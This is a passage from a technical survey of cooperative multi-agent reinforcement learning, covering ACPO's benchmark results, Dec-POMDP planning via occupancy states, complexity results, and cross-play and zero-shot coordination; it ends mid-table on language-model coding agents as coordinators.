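| Agent 2 knows the probability | 5 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Agent 2 knows the action | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

Agent 2 should switch to C once $\varepsilon$ passes 5/13, and the team does better than at the start only once $\varepsilon$ passes 5/8. The value of agent 2's best reply is convex in agent 1's probabilities, because it is the largest of several linear functions. A convex function has its maximum at a corner, where agent 1 doesn't randomise, and it can have lower peaks at other corners. Policy iteration compares the corners directly, whereas a small gradient step from near A leads back to A.

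Training agent 2 better can't fix this, because the calculation already assumes perfect replies. A different network can't fix it either, because the two agents draw their actions independently in each state, whatever function of $\varphi_1$ agent 2 uses. The team therefore always plays a product of separate policies, and no product close to (A, A) yields more than 5. So Ye and colleagues' theorem about multi-agent policy gradients applies to ACPO too, under the same conditions.

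Zhang and colleagues note a similar limit for average reward. If every policy eventually visits all states, a zero policy gradient guarantees the optimum for a single agent but not for a team with separate policies. ACPO's theorem gives the correct gradient of the team's reward, but following it can still lead the team to a suboptimal policy where the gradient is zero.

The PPO version is even closer to existing methods. In Appendix H, Matsunaga and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out part of the gradient, namely the effect of earlier agents' probabilities on later agents' choices. What remains is

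$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1})\,A(s,\mathbf a)\big],$$

with the probabilities $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1}$ held constant. MAPPO's agents would follow the same gradient if they received these probabilities as extra inputs. So when agent 1 updates its policy, it doesn't take into account that agent 2 will react.

### ACPO's results

Matsunaga and colleagues gave ACPO's PPO version the same settings as MAPPO, without further tuning, and about the same number of policy parameters. They first tested it in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch requested shelves without colliding. They used two maps, each with 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, and averaged the results over ten seeds. In all eight tasks, ACPO delivered more shelves than MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO, a relative of HAPPO that explicitly limits each policy change. QMIX learned nothing useful.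 ACPO needed more computation than MAPPO, taking 23 hours to train 12 robots compared with 16.

ACPO's lead grew with the number of robots, which Matsunaga and colleagues attribute to the greater need for coordination. But they used the benchmark's easy setting for two robots, the medium one for four and the hard one for eight and twelve, so only the comparison between eight and twelve robots changes the team size without also changing the setting.

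The second benchmark was SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge with random starting positions and unit types. The table shows the average return over five seeds, with standard errors.

| Task | ACPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.98 ± 0.47 | 17.03 ± 0.92 | 15.93 ± 0.54 | 16.53 ± 0.55 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 12.82 ± 1.39 | 11.84 ± 0.80 | 11.81 ± 0.63 | 14.33 ± 0.63 |
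| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 15.23 ± 0.30 | 14.57 ± 0.33 | 13.39 ± 0.50 | 14.53 ± 1.06 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 13.98 ± 1.43 | 12.03 ± 0.50 | 10.57 ± 0.58 | 13.50 ± 0.73 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.52 ± 1.18 | 12.48 ± 0.52 | 10.77 ± 0.35 | 14.61 ± 0.66 |

QMIX scored higher than ACPO on both Zerg tasks and averaged slightly higher over all five, 14.7 against 14.5. MAPPO was marginally ahead of ACPO on the first task. Matsunaga and colleagues write that ACPO matches or beats every other method on every task, which is true only if we count differences within the noise as ties. By that standard, ACPO's leads over MAPPO are also ties, because none exceeds 1.5 standard errors of the difference.

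They left HATRPO out of this comparison because they estimated that training it would take up to 40 days and thought earlier results showed it was weaker than HAPPO on SMACv2. But Zhong and colleagues, whose results they cite, found HATRPO better than HAPPO on 10 of 15 tasks from the two StarCraft benchmarks.

In the third benchmark, Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot. ACPO did as well as or better than MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on five tasks with two to six agents. Matsunaga and colleagues don't say how many seeds they averaged these results over. They also tested a second version of ACPO, based on TD3, a single-agent method that learns a deterministic action and adds noise to explore. This version also did as well as or better than its competitors, with the largest lead on a four-legged robot controlled by four agents. It is closer to the theory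 than the first version, because each agent adjusts its action to raise a value that includes later agents' reactions.

To find the source of the gains, Matsunaga and colleagues removed the chained values from the PPO version but let the agents keep their teammates' probabilities as inputs. This version performed about as well as MAPPO on four warehouse tasks, so the gain comes from chaining rather than the extra inputs.

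It's less clear why chaining helps. To judge an action of agent $i$, the PPO version adds up differences between successive values, such as

$$\gamma' V_{i+1}(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i)-V_i(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1}).$$

If all agents see $s$, this difference is the same whichever action agent $i$ draws from $\varphi_i$, so on average it doesn't change the direction of the update. The drawn action affects the update only through the reward and the next state, which MAPPO also uses. With exact values, the difference is zero, and the chained estimate is MAPPO's estimate times a positive constant for each agent, as long as both methods weight future steps the same way.

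In a fully observed task, chaining should therefore help only through side effects, such as less noisy value estimates or different step sizes for different agents. In the warehouse, agents see different things, so chaining could also help because a teammate's probabilities can carry information about what it has observed. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the benchmarks can show

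The guarantees for both systems assume that all agents see the same state, but in most of these benchmarks they don't. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) notes that StarCraft agents see only the units within a limited range, and that the full state is available only during training. *FP3O* (2023) classes Multi-Agent MuJoCo as partially observed because each agent controls its joints from local observations.

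Under these conditions, agents trained with TAD-PPO or ACPO can't compute their teammates' choices exactly. In the warehouse and StarCraft tasks, each ACPO agent therefore had an additional network that predicted its teammates' action probabilities from its own history. Scores measure how well the agents coordinated with the information they had, but neither a high nor a low score tests a theorem about agents that see everything.

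Some of the original StarCraft maps are also poor tests of acting on private information. *SMACv2* (2022) trained agents that saw only their own identity number and the current time step. These agents did much worse overall than agents with normal observations, but they still did well on a range of maps. On such maps, a team can succeed by following a fixed script. Separate policies can reproduce a script with no loss of performance, so TAD-PPO's distillation may lose more performance on less predictable tasks.

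SMACv2's random starts make scripts less useful. However, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) points out that SMACv2's designers didn't measure how much hidden information matters, and proposes separate tests of whether a task requires memory, private information and coordination.

Success with simulated robots may be even weaker evidence of coordination. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) concludes from experiments on MABrax, a faster version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo, that popular locomotion benchmarks may not adequately test multi-agent learning. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many methods with top scores on the StarCraft and football benchmarks can do worse than standard methods on other fully cooperative tasks.

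Small games with a known optimum are a better test of the guarantees. TAD-PPO passed such a test on its ten payoff tables. The obvious test for ACPO is its own three-by-three game, using neural networks that start close to (A, A) and learn by gradient steps. Matsunaga and colleagues solved that game only by policy iteration.

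## What takes its place when agents see different things?

Agents that see different things can't work out what their teammates will do, so the theorems about $\Gamma(M)$ don't apply to them. Their problem still has an exact single-agent version, but its decision maker chooses rules for turning what each agent has seen into an action, rather than choosing the actions themselves. This version is far larger than $\Gamma(M)$.

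### Private observations

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As in an MMDP, $n$ agents act at once and share a reward $r(s,\mathbf{a})$, but no agent sees the state $s$. After each step, agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_i$. The next state $s'$ and the observations $\mathbf{o}=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$ have joint probability $P(s',\mathbf{o}\mid s,\mathbf{a})$. The agents know the probabilities of the starting states. We assume they act for a fixed number of steps $T$, so the rewards need no discounting.

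An agent can act only on its private history $h_i$, the list of its own past actions and observations. Its policy therefore has one decision rule $\delta_i$ per step, which maps every possible private history to an action. An MMDP is the special case in which every agent observes the state.

A single agent with partial observations can replace its history with a belief, meaning a probability for each state of the world. Garrido-Merchán explains that this fails for a team because agent 1 must also predict agent 2's action, which depends on a history agent 1 has never seen. Agent 2 has the same problem with agent 1, so each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end.

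Distillation also fails when agents see different things. Agent 1's action is now $\delta_1(h_1)$, and agent 2 doesn't know $h_1$, so it can't determine the action even with a perfect copy of the rule $\delta_1$.

### Two rescuers

Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difficulty with a one-step problem. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and then enters a door. The team earns 10 if both enter the victim's door, loses 10 if both enter the wrong door, and loses $p$ if they split up.

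Suppose first that the rescuers can pool their signals. Both signals are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Otherwise the signals disagree and each door is equally likely to be the right one, so the rescuers pick one together and earn 0 on average. Their overall average reward is $6.4-0.4=6$ for any $p$.

Without pooling, each rescuer has four decision rules: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. The table covers all sixteen pairs of rules.

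| Decision rules | Average reward | $p=2$ | $p=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | $6-0.32p$ | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| Both always enter the same fixed door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One follows, the other always enters one door | $3-0.5p$ | 2 | −7 |
| One follows, the other does the opposite | $-0.68p$ | −1.36 | −13.6 |
| One does the opposite, the other always enters one door | $-3-0.5p$ | −4 | −13 |
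| Both do the opposite | $-6-0.32p$ | −6.64 | −12.4 |
| Each always enters a different door | $-p$ | −2 | −20 |

The team can achieve at most the larger of 0 and $6-0.32p$. Once $p$ exceeds 18.75, both rescuers should ignore their signals. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the signals are equally accurate in both columns, so whether they are worth using depends on the penalty for splitting up.

Training a coordination policy and then distilling it, as TAD-PPO does, doesn't solve this problem. Ye and colleagues prove their optimality theorem only for MMDPs, so TAD-PPO is a heuristic on partially observed tasks.

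It can fail, as in the rescuer example with $p=20$. During training, rescuer 2 learns which door rescuer 1 has chosen, so the best coordination policy is for rescuer 1 to follow its signal and for rescuer 2 to copy the choice. The team then averages 6, as much as it would by pooling the signals. After training, rescuer 2 has only its own signal, which agrees with rescuer 1's 68% of the time. The closest it can come to copying is to follow its own signal with probability 0.68 and do the opposite otherwise, and the team averages −4.62. If rescuer 2 instead always takes the more likely action, which is to follow its signal, the team averages −0.4. Both results are worse than the 0 the team would get by ignoring the signals.

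In an MMDP, we could avoid such losses by making the coordination policy deterministic before distilling it. Here the policy is already deterministic, but the loss remains because rescuer 2 lacks the information that the policy uses.

### Choosing rules instead of actions

We can get an exact single-agent version by imagining a planner who works before the agents start and sees none of their observations. For each step, the planner picks a joint decision rule $\delta=(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$, and each agent $i$ later uses $\delta_i$ to choose an action based on what it has observed.

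To compare decision rules, the planner needs to know how likely each situation is. The occupancy state $\xi_t$ gives the probability of every combination of world state $s$ and joint history $h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$ at step $t$, given the rules chosen so far. For the rescuers, once the signals have arrived, it has eight entries:

| Signals to rescuers 1 and 2 | Victim left | Victim right |
|---|---|---|
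| Left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, prove that the planner faces an MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. The reward is the average over all situations:

$$R(\xi_t,\delta_t)=\sum_{s,h}\xi_t(s,h)\,r\big(s,\delta_t(h)\big).$$

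If both rescuers follow their signals, the reward is 10 for each entry of 0.32, −10 for each entry of 0.02, and $-p$ for each of the four entries of 0.08. The expected reward is $6-0.32p$, as before.

The next occupancy state follows from the current one and the chosen rules:

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s',(h,\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o})\big)=\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{a}=\delta_t(h)\big]\sum_s \xi_t(s,h)\,P(s',\mathbf{o}\mid s,\mathbf{a}).$$

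The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the rules prescribe $\mathbf{a}$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The sum spreads the probability of $h$ over the states and observations that can follow.

This transition involves no chance. The world is still random, but the occupancy state already lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the planner never learns which one occurs. The optimality equation is therefore

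$$V_t^{*}(\xi)=\max_{\delta}\big[R(\xi,\delta)+V_{t+1}^{*}(\xi')\big],$$

where $\xi'$ is the next occupancy state and $V_T^{*}=0$.

The reduction is exact because a sequence of joint decision rules is equivalent to a set of separate policies, and the planner's rewards add up to the team's expected reward. The agents don't need the occupancy state when they act, because each finds its action by looking up its own history in its own rule.

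Longer problems work the same way but have longer histories. Suppose the rescuers wait for a second signal before they enter, and $p=20$. If each goes right only when both of their own signals point right, and left otherwise, the team earns about 0.62 on average, so private information is now worth using. The rescuers must respond to mixed signals in the same way, because if one goes left on mixed signals and the other goes right, the average falls to about −1.42.

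If the rescuers each wait for ten signals, the occupancy state has $2\times 4^{10}$, or 2,097,152, entries. Dibangoye and colleagues show that the planner can merge two of an agent's histories without loss if they imply the same probabilities for the world state and the other agents' histories. Here the order of the signals doesn't matter, so each rescuer needs to remember only how many pointed left. That leaves eleven cases per rescuer and 242 entries in all. Other problems may allow much less merging.

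An occupancy state is a list of probabilities that can vary continuously, so the planner can't keep a table with one value for each. It can instead use the fact that the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex in $\xi$. If we fix all the remaining decision rules, the expected reward is an average weighted by the entries of $\xi$, so it is linear in $\xi$, and the optimal value is the largest of finitely many such linear functions. Evaluating a plan at one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound on the optimal value at every other. Dibangoye and colleagues use these bounds in a planning algorithm called FB-HSVI and prove that it finds an optimal solution in finite time.

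### When the agents share some information

In many teams, the agents have some information in common. For example, robots may exchange their sensor readings with a delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, analyse such teams by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule for choosing an action based on its private information.

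They illustrate the advantage with two agents who see the same shared bit and one private bit each, and who choose between two actions. A complete rule gives an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has $2^4=16$ rules and the team has $16^2=256$ pairs to compare. The coordinator can solve the problem separately for each value of the shared bit. A prescription then only has to give an action for each value of the private bit, so each agent has $2^2=4$ prescriptions. That leaves 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

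The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, the standard model of a single agent with partial observations. The hidden state consists of the world state and all the agents' private information. The coordinator keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities as the common information grows. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of policies for the agents corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. An optimal strategy for the coordinator therefore gives the agents an optimal set of policies.

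Every agent has the common information, so each can compute all the prescriptions and apply its own, and the team needs no actual coordinator while it acts. As in an MMDP, the agents must use the same strategy and break ties the same way.

Both reductions are special cases of the coordinator's problem. If the agents all see the state and have no private information, a prescription is an action, and the coordinator is the central controller of an MMDP. If the agents share no information except the plan, the coordinator is the planner who sees nothing, and its probabilities are the occupancy state.

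Between these extremes, even delayed sharing can help a lot. If the agents share all their observations and actions one step late, only each agent's latest observation is private. With two possible observations and two possible actions, each agent then has four possible prescriptions at every step, however long the task lasts.

Common information can also be worth more than private information of the same quality. With $p=20$, the rescuers' two private signals are worth nothing, but a single public signal that is right with probability 0.8 would earn the team 6, because both rescuers could follow it without risk of splitting up.

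### What the exact version costs

The number of policies grows quickly with the horizon. Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 deterministic joint policies for two agents with two actions and two observations over three steps. Each agent may face one history at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, so it has $2^7$ policies. Over five steps, the same calculation gives $2^{62}$, or about $4.6\times10^{18}$, joint policies.

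No method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents has a joint policy that earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means the problem is among the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and any exact algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a single agent that sees the state, the same problem can be solved in polynomial time.

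The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether we can cover a large square grid with given types of tile so that all neighbouring tiles fit together. The environment picks two positions at random and shows each agent only its own, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. The team gets a reward of −1 if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. Otherwise it gets 0.

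If each agent knew both positions, the two could agree on a pair of tiles that fits. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of getting 0 only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A Dec-POMDP with a short description can therefore encode a very large tiling problem. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment needs only 40 steps to give the agents their positions, but each agent's policy must specify a tile for each of more than a million cells.

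With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their observations together always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues prove this by adding an agent that sees everything but can't affect anything. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case, and even finding approximate solutions is intractable in general, as Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*.

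Some restricted problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. The features they study include agents whose movements and observations don't affect each other, and tasks in which the team must reach a goal. They find that letting the agents communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they consider.

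The occupancy-state method also needs a model of the world, because the planner must know the probabilities $P(s',\mathbf{o}\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ to compute the next occupancy state, whereas Q-learning on $\Gamma(M)$ needs only samples of what happens. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes the occupancy-state reduction as a planning tool that becomes a learning tool only under further assumptions. A team could first estimate the probabilities from experience, but errors in the estimates would carry over into every later occupancy state.

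### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

A planner choosing a joint decision rule has the same difficulty as a controller choosing a joint action, but on a much larger scale. If each of $n$ agents has $m$ possible histories, there are $|A|^{nm}$ joint rules. Since $m$ can grow exponentially with time, the number of rules can grow doubly exponentially.

Peralez and colleagues apply the sequential construction to this problem. Their planner chooses a decision rule for agent 1, then one for agent 2, and so on, but the agents still act at the same time. Choosing in sequence loses nothing and the order doesn't matter, for the same reason as with actions.

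The rescuers' table shows how this works. For each rule that the planner could give rescuer 1, we can find rescuer 2's best reply:

| Rescuer 1's rule | Best reply and value, $p=2$ | Best reply and value, $p=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | Follow, 5.36 | Follow, −0.4 |
| Always go left | Follow, 2 | Always go left, 0 |
| Always go right | Follow, 2 | Always go right, 0 |
| Do the opposite | Follow, −1.36 | Do the opposite, −12.4 |

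The planner picks "follow" for rescuer 1 if $p=2$ and a fixed door if $p=20$, and both choices lead to the optimum. It fits rescuer 2's rule to rescuer 1's rule, and neither rescuer needs to know what the other has heard. In a coordination policy, rescuer 2 would instead respond to the door that rescuer 1 has chosen.

Choosing in turn doesn't by itself remove the double exponential, because a single agent still has $|A|^m$ decision rules. The rest of the saving comes from the linear functions that make up the value. Each function corresponds to a fixed plan for everything that the planner has yet to choose, including the later agents' rules at the current step. For one such plan, let $\beta(s,h,a)$ be the expected reward from now on if agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ after joint history $h$. (At this point $h$ also includes the actions that result from the rules already chosen for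 earlier agents.) The value of a rule $\delta_i$ is then

$$\sum_{h_i}\Big[\sum_{s,\,h_{-i}}\xi(s,h)\,\beta\big(s,h,\delta_i(h_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's histories. Each bracket depends on agent $i$'s action after only one of its own histories, so the planner can choose the best action for each history separately. With ten histories and three actions, this takes 30 sums instead of a comparison of $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules. For two such agents, a planner who chose jointly would face about 3.5 billion rules.

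The planner repeats the calculation for each stored linear function and keeps the best result. Peralez and colleagues call this a backup and prove that, in the sequential version, it takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions. In the simultaneous version, a backup takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Planners can use mixed-integer programming to avoid listing every joint rule, but this can also be slow. The sequential version needs $n$ times as many steps, but Peralez and colleagues expect this to matter much less than the time each backup takes.

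This doesn't contradict the result of Bernstein and colleagues, because both quantities in the polynomial can be enormous. The occupancy state can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents, and an exact solution may need very many linear functions.

The rescuers with $p=20$ show why the functions matter. Suppose the planner has stored only the plan where rescuer 2 follows its signal. When rescuer 1 hears "left", going left contributes −0.2 to the team's average and going right contributes −6.8. The same holds in reverse for "right", so the planner tells rescuer 1 to follow its signal too, for a total of −0.4. Following is each rescuer's best reply to the other, so changing one rescuer's rule at a time can't improve the plan. A planner that has also stored the plan where rescuer 2 always goes left finds that rescuer 1 should always go left too, which earns 0.

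### Results of the sequential planner

Peralez and colleagues tested the idea with oSARSA, a planning algorithm based on the single-agent learning method SARSA. It repeatedly builds a sequence of decision rules and updates their values backwards from the end. To reduce computation, it stores only one linear function per step, so it can get stuck as the rescuers do. Random exploration and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse plan, help it escape. The algorithm is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the optimum if it runs long enough, but not within any fixed run length.

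They compared a sequential and a simultaneous version of oSARSA. Each run had one processor core and a limit of one hour, and the results are the best of three runs. The largest difference was in box pushing, a standard task for two agents:

| Horizon | Sequential oSARSA | Simultaneous oSARSA | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 224.26 | 219.19 | 223.74 |
| 20 | 470.43 | 441.98 | 458.10 |
| 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 |
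| 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | not available |

At horizon 100, the sequential version scored 25% higher than the simultaneous one. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own, scored 223.48 at horizon 10, between the scores of the two versions, but only 560.16 at horizon 100.

On the seven two-agent tasks, the sequential version did better than the simultaneous one in 11 of the 28 combinations of task and horizon. The two tied in 15, and the simultaneous version ran out of time in the other two. Peralez and colleagues write that the sequential version outperformed the simultaneous one on all seven tasks, but the two had equal scores at every horizon on two of them.

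The advantage is clearer for larger teams. In 22 tests with three to seven agents, the simultaneous version finished within the hour only five times, while the sequential version always produced a plan. With seven recycling robots and a horizon of 10, the sequential version's plan scored 185.50, compared with 91.07 for independent Q-learning and 85.07 for A2C, a policy gradient method whose agents also learned separately.

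These plans aren't always optimal, however. In the tiger problem, agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before they decide which door to open. For five agents, the sequential version found a plan worth 3.84 over four steps but only −5.43 over eight. Listening gives a two-agent team a reward of −2 per step, and the five-agent result of −4 over two steps suggests the same reward. If so, the five agents could get −4.16 over eight steps by following the four-step plan and then listening four times, which is better than the eight-step plan the planner found in one hour.

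## What if a teammate is outside the plan or wants something else?

The sequential MDP assumes that one planner sets every agent's policy and that all agents want the same thing. But warehouse robots may have to work around people or another company's robots, which the planner can't instruct. If these teammates behave in a fixed way, the planner's agents still face an MDP. Its solution is the best they can do with those teammates, but it may be much worse than what the whole team could achieve.

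### One agent among fixed teammates

Suppose agent $i$'s teammates follow fixed policies $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ that depend only on the state. For agent $i$, their choices are one more source of chance, so we can average over them, as we did earlier with motors that slip:

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\,r(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

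where $a_{-i}$ lists everyone else's actions. Both averages depend only on the state and agent $i$'s own action, so agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP with $|A|$ actions. The value of a policy $\pi_i$ in this MDP is the team's value $J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$. An optimal policy is therefore a best response to the teammates.

In the game with nine outcomes, if the teammate always plays 1, agent 1's best response is to play 1 too, which earns 5 instead of 10. No learning method can get agent 1 the 10, because the teammate would have to play something else.

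A best response can also lead a team into a bad habit. Garrido-Merchán gives this example:

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If agent 2 is still exploring at random, agent 1's actions are worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average, so its best response is action 2. If agent 2 then adapts to agent 1, it also settles on action 2, and the team earns 4 instead of 10.

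A planner that controls several but not all of the agents can average over only the actions of the agents it doesn't control. The agents it controls then form a smaller MMDP, and the sequential construction and distillation still apply to them.

### Teammates that remember or learn

A teammate's choice may also depend on its memory, for example of past collisions. If agent $i$ can see that memory, we can add it to the state and still have an MDP. If not, the problem becomes a POMDP whose hidden state includes the memory. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) treats the teammates' policies themselves as hidden.

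For example, suppose the game with nine outcomes repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, and agent 2 either always plays 0 or always plays 1, with equal probability. Agent 1 should try 0 first, which earns −10 on average. It then knows which teammate it has and can match it from the next step on, so the plan is worth

$$-10+0.9\left(\tfrac12\times 100+\tfrac12\times 50\right)=57.5.$$

An agent that ignored the past could do no better than play 0 every time, which is worth −100.

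Ribeiro and colleagues use beliefs of this kind when the agent sees neither its teammates' actions nor any reward. Their algorithm has a library of possible tasks, each with a policy for the teammates. It solves every task in advance as a POMDP, updates the probability of each task from what the agent observes, and mixes the solutions in proportion to those probabilities. Each solution assumes the agent already knows the task, so the agent doesn't deliberately choose actions that would reveal it.

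Remembering the past helps an agent only if it has learned how to use that memory. Knott and colleagues wrote a set of tests for agents that play Overcooked, a game in which players cook and serve soup together. In one test, the partner stops moving and the agent should take over its work. None of the deep reinforcement learning agents they tested scored above 65% overall.

When the teammates are learning too, $P_i$ and $r_i$ change with every update. In the earlier two-by-two game, which pays −20 at (0, 0), 9 at (1, 1) and 10 otherwise, suppose each agent plays the best response to the other's last action. From (1, 1) both switch to 0, then both switch back to 1, and they repeat this cycle forever, with an average reward of −5.5. Each agent solves its MDP correctly, but the MDP has changed by the time it acts. Stored experience also goes out of date, because it reflects the teammates' old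 policies. Methods that improve one agent at a time avoid this cycle, but they need someone to schedule the updates.

### Good teams that can't mix

Teammates can also fail to coordinate after all learning has ended. Suppose two companies each train a team for the two-by-two game. One team learns to play (0, 1) and the other (1, 0), so each team earns the maximum of 10. If we pair agent 1 from the first team with agent 2 from the second, they play (0, 0) and get −20. The opposite pairing plays (1, 1) and gets 9. The companies would have avoided this if they had agreed on a tie-breaking rule.

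A team's self-play score is its reward when its agents play with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score of two teams $A$ and $B$ is the average over the mixed pairs:

$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac12\Big[J(\pi_1^A,\pi_2^B)+J(\pi_1^B,\pi_2^A)\Big].$$

In the example, the self-play score is 10 and the cross-play score is −5.5. The value theorem for $\Gamma(M)$ applies only to self-play, and an algorithm that always finds an optimal policy can still have a terrible cross-play score.

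*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pick the same one, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes those nine from each other, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine. They would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

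Other-Play finds this solution by training each agent with a partner whose states and actions it has relabelled at random:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as a reshuffling of the nine levers. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels yields little reward under this objective. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

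Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from others. Agents trained with SAD, then a leading self-play method, scored 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play between runs that differed in network design, random seed or both. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

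In a small trial, 20 people scored 15.75 on average with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Yet the self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so that kind of cross-play is weak evidence of how well an agent will do with people.

Larger teams remained difficult. In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play.

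### Cross-play in 2025 and 2026

Cross-play between runs of the same method has since become almost perfect in two-player Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, achieved this with ordinary independent PPO by raising its bonus for random behaviour. Increasing the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. After training, the agents always take their most likely action, which recovers much of the reward lost to randomness.

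Forkel and colleagues prove that, for policies stored in a table, exact gradient training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point if the bonus is large enough. That policy may be a poor one, as with the entropy bonus of Zhang and colleagues. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can show Bob the pet, which loses the team 8 points and leaves a total of 2 if he then guesses correctly, or she can end the game for 1 point. Under a strong bonus, Bob sometimes guesses wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice learns to end the game. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the agents could barely play.

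Training in varied environments can also help. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained one policy on a huge range of generated Overcooked kitchens and found that this improved cross-play more than training with a range of partners.

Most of these scores come from a single program run with different random seeds, whereas different programmers would write real partners. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai. They varied details such as the network type and the learning rate schedule, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with themselves. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. The small difference is reassuring, but one team wrote all 11 versions, and programmers working from a written description might produce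 versions that differ more.

The best recent results come from language models that write the agents' policies as computer programs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two hours to write a program that would cooperate with unknown partners. The model could test its program only by self-play. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention while they play, ordinary self-play training scored 194 with its own partner and −30 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own partners and 218 in cross-play. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

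In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also paired their agents with bots that play like people:

| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human conventions |
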